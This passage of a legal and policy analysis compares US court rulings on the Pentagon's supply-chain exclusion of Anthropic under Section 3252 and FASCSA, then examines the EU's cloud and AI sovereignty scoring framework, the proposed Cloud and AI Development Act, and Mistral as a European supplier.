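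Both statutes require the same written finding about less intrusive measures, so the courts' disagreement on this point doesn't come from the statutes. Lin found no reasoning behind Hegseth's statement, while the D.C. Circuit accepted his preference for a clean break. Lin also objected under Section 3252's rule on reporting to Congress, but her main objection was that Hegseth had not considered the alternatives, which would matter just as much under FASCSA.

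The two courts partly conflict on due process. Congress expressly allowed officials to make an urgent FASCSA decision before the supplier replies, and Section 3252 also lets them limit what they disclose. But no statute can exempt the government from the Constitution, and Lin disagreed with the D.C. Circuit that the situation was urgent.

The two courts conflict most clearly over free speech. Lin considered the president's order, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation together. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion, so it had fewer angry statements to explain. But Hegseth made both designations on the same day in the same dispute, so it is hard to see how criticism of the government could be a principal reason for one and unconnected with the other.

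The Pentagon's loss in California had fairly little effect, because the surviving FASCSA exclusion covers more kinds of technology than the Section 3252 designation did. Under the exclusion, contractors may not supply or use Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether this includes a contractor's company-wide accounting tool built on Claude. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports the Justice Department's position that the narrower Section 3252 designation would not have stopped a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

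The California ruling still protects Anthropic's other business. It blocks the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to cut the company off from every military contractor.

### A supplier that can suspend an unpaid account

Suppose a company hosts software that the Pentagon uses to assign crews to missile defence units. The contract lets the company suspend access if an invoice is 60 days overdue. The clause is ordinary, the Pentagon agreed to it, and the company has never used it.

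Under Section 3252, the software would probably count as part of a national security system because it helps to command military forces. A suspension would also "deny" its use. But on Lin's reading the Pentagon could not use this power, because the company is not an adversary and enforcing a published clause is neither sabotage nor subversion.

FASCSA gives a different result. The company is "any person". It has arranged its software so that it can cut off a customer, which fits the majority's meaning of "manipulate", and by suspending service it would be declining to allow the Pentagon to use the product. This meets the definition even though the company only wants to be paid. National Law Review uses much the same example to show how far the ruling reaches, and adds that a developer could also qualify if it can send out software updates, as most modern software companies can.

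The Pentagon would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. It should struggle to do so, because it could pay its bills on time or ask the company to delete the clause. If the company refused, the case would begin to resemble Anthropic's, and judges might again allow exclusion.

If the company had hidden a switch that let it disable the software during a price dispute, FASCSA would apply on Henderson's reading as well as the majority's, because the company would have acted deceptively. Section 3252 might also apply, but the Pentagon would still have to show that an American company with a commercial grievance was an adversary.

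### How far could the power reach?

CCIA argues that the court has turned a protection against foreign espionage into a "potentially coercive mechanism" for government purchasing. If a supplier wants to limit how the Pentagon uses its product, the Pentagon can now not only refuse to buy it but also exclude the supplier from other companies' military contracts. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* quotes a letter to Congress warning that no "serious entrepreneur or investor" could build around such a market.

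The government replies that Hegseth's decision rested on "concrete concerns" about Anthropic's behaviour over several months. Its lawyers told the D.C. Circuit that judges should defer most when an official is predicting a threat to national security. Judges do lack the military and intelligence experience to make such predictions. Michael welcomed the ruling, writing that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no company could "insert their opinions in the chain of command".

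The Pentagon also says it needs more than the right to choose another supplier, because an unwanted product can return through a subcontractor. Lin answered that ordinary rules already bar contractors from giving debarred companies subcontracts worth more than $45,000. But those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which could include a standard AI model, so the Pentagon's concern has some merit. It could solve this by forbidding the product in its contracts, without labelling the maker a security threat.

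The critics' fear of unlimited power is somewhat overstated. FASCSA governs what an agency buys and what its contractors use in that work, so an excluded company can still sell to everyone else. The agency must also put its findings in writing and hear the supplier's objections. These limits will restrain officials only if judges examine the findings closely, as Lin did. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier facing exclusion is unlikely to win by disputing the meaning of "manipulate", and its best argument will usually be that officials ignored an easier solution.

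### The rehearing request and Congress

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reports that they argued Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. The government filed its opposition on 18 November.

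In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicts that the full court will probably rehear the case. He points to three major cases since 2018 where the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a developed argument to consider. The rehearing request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. If the court grants it, the exclusion will stay in force meanwhile unless the judges suspend it, which they declined to do in April.

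After a refusal, Anthropic could still ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. But the Supreme Court often waits for appeals courts to disagree, and only one has ruled on the designations so far. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, could issue a second ruling. The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction there in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit had decided.

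Congress could settle the definition's meaning sooner. In July the Congressional Research Service listed Congress's options as closer oversight, new legislation or waiting for the courts. The defence bill for fiscal 2027 would be a natural place for a change, since Section 3252 began in a defence act, but the two chambers had not agreed on a text by mid-November.

The simplest amendment would replace "any person" in FASCSA with "an adversary". It would reverse the D.C. Circuit's interpretation, but it could also stop agencies from using the power against a supplier whose carelessness makes its product dangerous. Congress could instead state that openly disclosed contract terms and product limits are not manipulation. The Pentagon could still reject a supplier over such limits, but only through its ordinary purchasing powers.

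## The European Union's sovereignty tests for cloud and AI suppliers

The Pentagon removed an American supplier it no longer trusted. European governments worry instead that Washington could order an American company to hand over their data or stop serving them. According to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), three non-European companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not grown since.

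### What a foreign order can do

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even when the company stores it abroad. Digital Magazin's *Cloud* reports that University of Cologne experts advising Germany's interior ministry concluded that this includes data in EU data centres. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened. The power is therefore well established, but there is little public evidence that US authorities have used it against a European government.

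In February 2025, President Trump authorised sanctions against officials of the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The Associated Press reported in May that the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Many European politicians concluded that an American company would cut off a public body if the US government ordered it to.

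Microsoft says that it never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Its account leaves unclear who decided to disconnect him. The case is weaker evidence than the politicians suggested, because the court as a whole kept its service, but a prosecutor's sudden loss of email is still a continuity problem. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source German package.

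A much broader interruption followed on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. According to Mondaq, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't identify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known use of US export controls of this kind.

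The models became available again about three weeks later. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate releases with the US government and report malicious activity.

Hosting the models in Europe would not have helped, because the order applied to users by nationality, wherever they were. A contract would not have helped much either, since a supplier can't promise to disobey its own government. But Anthropic's older models kept working, so an agency that hadn't yet moved to the new ones would have lost nothing.

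### Eight objectives and a minimum level

The European Commission could already test for this risk with its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which it had written for one of its own purchases of cloud services. The framework divides sovereignty, which roughly means freedom from foreign control, into eight objectives.

| Objective | Weight in the score | Examples of what officials examine |
|---|---|---|
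| Strategic | 15% | Where decision-makers are, and whether the service could survive an order to stop |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the encryption keys, and where AI models are trained and hosted |
| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans could run the service without the foreign supplier |
| Supply chain | 20% | Origin of the hardware and software |
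| Technology | 15% | Open standards, open-source licences, European computing capability |
| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, security teams under EU law, independent audits |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy use, reuse of equipment, carbon reporting |

Legal exposure counts for only 10% of the sovereignty score, although it causes most of the political concern. The Commission says the weight is low because its purchasing procedure already has significant legal safeguards.

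Officials also give each objective a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL:

- SEAL-0: companies outside the EU have exclusive control, under foreign law.
- SEAL-1: EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce, and control is still exclusively foreign.
- SEAL-2: EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain and foreign companies have indirect control.
- SEAL-3: foreign control is marginal.
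- SEAL-4: the EU has complete control, with no critical foreign dependencies.

A tender sets a minimum level for each objective, and officials reject any bid that misses one. They then use the weighted score to compare the bids that remain, as part of the marks for quality:

Sovereignty score = the sum, over all eight objectives, of (points earned ÷ maximum points) × weight

Officials therefore can't let a high average make up for one serious weakness. This applies even to the environmental objective, which counts for only 5% of the score. The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* requires a documented and transparent environmental approach at SEAL-2, so a supplier that kept its energy use secret could lose the contract.

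### An American and a European model under the test

Suppose an EU agency wants a hosted model and sets SEAL-2 as the minimum for every objective. An American developer offers its model from a data centre it runs in Frankfurt. A French developer offers a closed model, whose weights it doesn't publish, and runs it on American chips in servers rented from a European cloud company. The levels and points in the table are illustrative, but the scoring weights are the Commission's.

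| Objective | Weight | American model: level and points out of 10 | European model: level and points out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | SEAL-1, 2 | SEAL-3, 8 |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | SEAL-1, 2 | SEAL-3, 8 |
| Data and AI | 10% | SEAL-2, 5 | SEAL-3, 8 |
| Operational | 15% | SEAL-2, 4 | SEAL-3, 8 |
| Supply chain | 20% | SEAL-2, 3 | SEAL-3, 4 |
| Technology | 15% | SEAL-2, 4 | SEAL-2, 6 |
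| Security and compliance | 10% | SEAL-2, 7 | SEAL-3, 7 |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | SEAL-3, 8 | SEAL-3, 6 |
| Result | 100% | SEAL-1, score 39% | SEAL-2, score 67% |

The American bid fails on the first two objectives, so its score of 39% doesn't count. A lower price or a more accurate model wouldn't make up for those failures.

The American developer could instead license a copy of its model to an independent European operator, which could keep running it if the US government cut off updates. Suppose this raises the bid to SEAL-2 and 5 points on both the strategic and legal objectives, and to 6 points on the operational objective. The bid would then qualify, with a score of 49.5%.

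From here the weighted score counts toward the award but may not decide it. If sovereignty were worth 20 of the 100 award points (also an illustrative figure), the European bid would earn 13.4 and the American bid 9.9. The American developer could make up the 3.5-point gap with a slightly better or cheaper service.

A minimum of SEAL-3 would exclude both bids. In its guidance, the Commission expects mostly open-source technology at that level, and the French developer's model is closed. The developer's American chips would be an obstacle only at SEAL-4, which the Commission admits is not a relevant level today because Europe depends on foreign chips and other hardware.

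### The Commission's own purchase

Marchandon, writing for Reuters, reports that the Commission awarded a tender worth €180 million over six years on 17 April 2026. That averages €30 million a year, a small amount for cloud services used by institutions across the EU. The European Commission (2026) set SEAL-2 as the minimum and chose four winners:

- Post Telecom of Luxembourg, with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, at SEAL-3
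- STACKIT, part of Germany's Schwarz Group, at SEAL-3
- Scaleway, part of France's Iliad Group, at SEAL-3
- Proximus of Belgium, with S3NS, Clarence and the French AI developer Mistral, at SEAL-2

Services built on American technology could therefore qualify. S3NS is a joint venture between Google Cloud and the French defence company Thales, and the Proximus group uses Google's technology in an environment that only EU companies operate.

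The Commission's claim that the winners "cannot be blocked by a non-EU third party" is too strong. Under its own guidance, a SEAL-2 service would keep running after a break with the foreign technology supplier but would lose updates and security patches. An agency would have some time to move, but the service would become less safe each month. Even the SEAL-3 winners would struggle to expand if the United States stopped selling AI chips to Europe.

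The assessment also relied heavily on bidders' own answers to 43 questions, 19 of which they answered separately for each technical layer of the service. Officials checked the answers against supporting documents and public information, which the Commission acknowledges took them a lot of effort.

### The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would extend similar tests to public buyers throughout the EU. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) reports that the two members leading Parliament's work presented their suggested changes on 11 November. Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento* gives 1 December as the date for the committee debate. At the start of December, Parliament and the member states' governments still had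 to agree on a text. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

The Act has four "Union assurance levels", which are separate from the SEAL levels. The table includes the share of government data that, according to Digital Magazin, the Commission expects at each level.

| Level | Main requirements | Expected share | Could a US-controlled supplier qualify? |
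|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A company established in the EU, with its equipment and customer data there | 70% | Generally yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU too, independent audits, and measures to prevent foreign disruption or access to data | 20% | Possibly, with a separate European operation |
| 3 | No foreign control, except from countries the Commission approves, and staff who are EU citizens | 9% | Only if the Commission approves the United States |
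| 4 | No foreign control at all, including over how the software develops | 1% | No |

Within a year of the Act's entry into force, governments would have to assess which activities help preserve public order, in fields such as defence, justice, health and energy, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. They would repeat this at least every two years. Other public bodies would have to use at least level 1. If an assessment required a move to another service, the government would have up to 12 months to switch. On the present timetable, the first required moves might not finish until around the end of 2029.

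Buyers could make exceptions when no adequate approved service exists, when a similar tender in the past year attracted no suitable bidder, or when compliance would cost disproportionately more. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* points to the cost exception as a reason organisations might stay with American companies. The Act doesn't set a percentage for "disproportionate", so a reluctant buyer would have some room to argue that the extra cost qualifies.

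Level 2 is the hardest for AI. A supplier under foreign control must show that it has made foreign disruption impossible, but Anthropic had to obey the June order. An American developer could probably meet the requirement only by giving a European operator a copy of the weights and giving up control over whether the model runs. However, the US government might refuse to let the weights leave the country.

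The exception at level 3 is unlikely to help American companies soon. A country can be approved only if it has no measures that could compel a supplier to disrupt its service, and the June order compelled a supplier to do that. But Digital Magazin cites a November report by the news site netzpolitik.org that the Commission can still admit American companies, and it could come under pressure to do so in trade talks.

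The Act also treats AI unevenly, because its assurance levels apply to cloud services, which would probably include a hosted model but perhaps not one that an agency runs on its own computers. In an annex, the European Commission leaves hardware out of the criteria. This avoids the problem that made SEAL-4 unusable, but a service could meet the strictest level while depending entirely on American chips.

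The Act's separate rule on innovative purchases expressly covers AI systems. It requires buyers to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to Europe's cloud and AI industry, but that credit must not decide the award. Mondaq reports a cap of 15 points out of 120.

Parliament's two lead members think the levels could mean different things in different countries. They warn of "label shopping", in which a supplier seeks approval wherever it is easiest, and want common standards and accredited auditors. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports that they also want one EU list of which sectors need which level, and assessments by private companies in critical sectors. A single list would make the rules more consistent, but a government might know better than the EU which of its databases would be most damaging to lose.

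### Mistral as a test case

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is the most obvious European supplier for a government worried about American control. In November 2025, France and Germany announced plans to work with Mistral and the software company SAP on AI for public administration. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the military and several public research bodies access to Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

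Mistral does well on control because it is a French company and has published the weights of many of its models, so a ministry could keep a copy running if the company failed or changed its terms. But the choice of host can undo part of that advantage. In the Commission's purchase, Mistral belongs to the only winning group that reached no higher than SEAL-2.

Mistral's ownership could also change. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, led a €1.7 billion investment in September 2025 and took about 11% of Mistral, but American investors, including Nvidia, also own shares. Mistral would no longer qualify for level 3 under the proposed Act if an American company bought it. France can block foreign takeovers of sensitive companies, and a government customer could ask for the right to leave the contract and keep the model if control of Mistral changed.

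Mistral's financial stability is a bigger doubt. Anthropic raised about forty times as much in its November share sale as Mistral did in that 2025 round. Mistral may need less money because it isn't trying to match every American model. But a government signing a five-year contract should still examine its audited accounts and cash, as British officials would, because European ownership doesn't ensure that a supplier can pay for computing power.

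Performance may be the weakest point. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said Mistral had "fallen far behind" over the past two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. He also said Europe lacked the large data centres and power generation that any new competitor would need. The SEAL levels and the sovereignty score don't measure how good a model's answers are, so a buyer has to test that separately.

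How much the gap matters depends on the work. Suppose an office sorts 10,000 letters a month, and the American model gets 95% right while the European model gets 90% right. The European model makes 500 more mistakes. If staff need ten minutes to correct each one, that takes about 83 hours, or roughly half of one employee's month. Many governments would accept that extra work for a service the US government can't easily stop. But if a cyber defence team needs a model that can find flaws before an attacker does, extra staff may not make up for a weaker model.

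### Higher prices, weaker models and protectionism

The European preference for innovative purchases could raise prices, but only within limits. Suppose price is worth 60 of the 120 points, and a European bid costs 25% more than an equally good American one. If officials award price points in proportion to the lowest bid, the European company gets 48, 12 fewer than its rival. It could still win if it earned all 15 points for its European contribution and its rival earned none. If its bid cost 40% more, it would get about 43 price points and lose narrowly, even with those 15 points.

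Supporters reply that European companies need customers before they can grow and cut costs. Reinier van Lanschot, one of the two lead members, says these companies are asking for customers, not subsidies. That is a reasonable argument for industrial policy, but it isn't evidence that a particular service is more secure. A government should be able to say how much of a higher price pays for continuity and how much supports European industry.

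The charge of protectionism is awkward for the Commission because its spokesperson told Euronews after the June order that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", yet the Act would treat suppliers differently according to who controls them. The Commission can reply that American companies remain eligible at the levels where it expects about 90% of government data to be held. The stricter levels are easier to defend as security measures than the 15 points are, because they address a power that the United States has used.

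An ownership test addresses the risk that a foreign government will order a supplier to stop service, which ordinary security controls can't prevent. The law firm CMS calls restrictions on foreign providers blunt and "arguably ineffective" against sovereignty risk. This criticism is partly fair, since a European company can also go bankrupt, suffer a breach or withdraw a product.

Researchers also disagree about whether Europe should build its own frontier models. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin says it must, because American models can be shut off at any time. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access to them through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen seemed closer to Röttger's view in September, when she said that Europe doesn't need to develop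 frontier technology to gain the most from it.

That position is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own tests, since under its guidance, AI at SEAL-3 should be designed in the EU. If Europe doesn't build frontier models, public bodies with the most sensitive work will have to accept weaker ones or ask for exceptions. Röttger's trade threats might deter Washington from another order like the one in June, but they would take time to work, and an agency would still need a model in the meantime.
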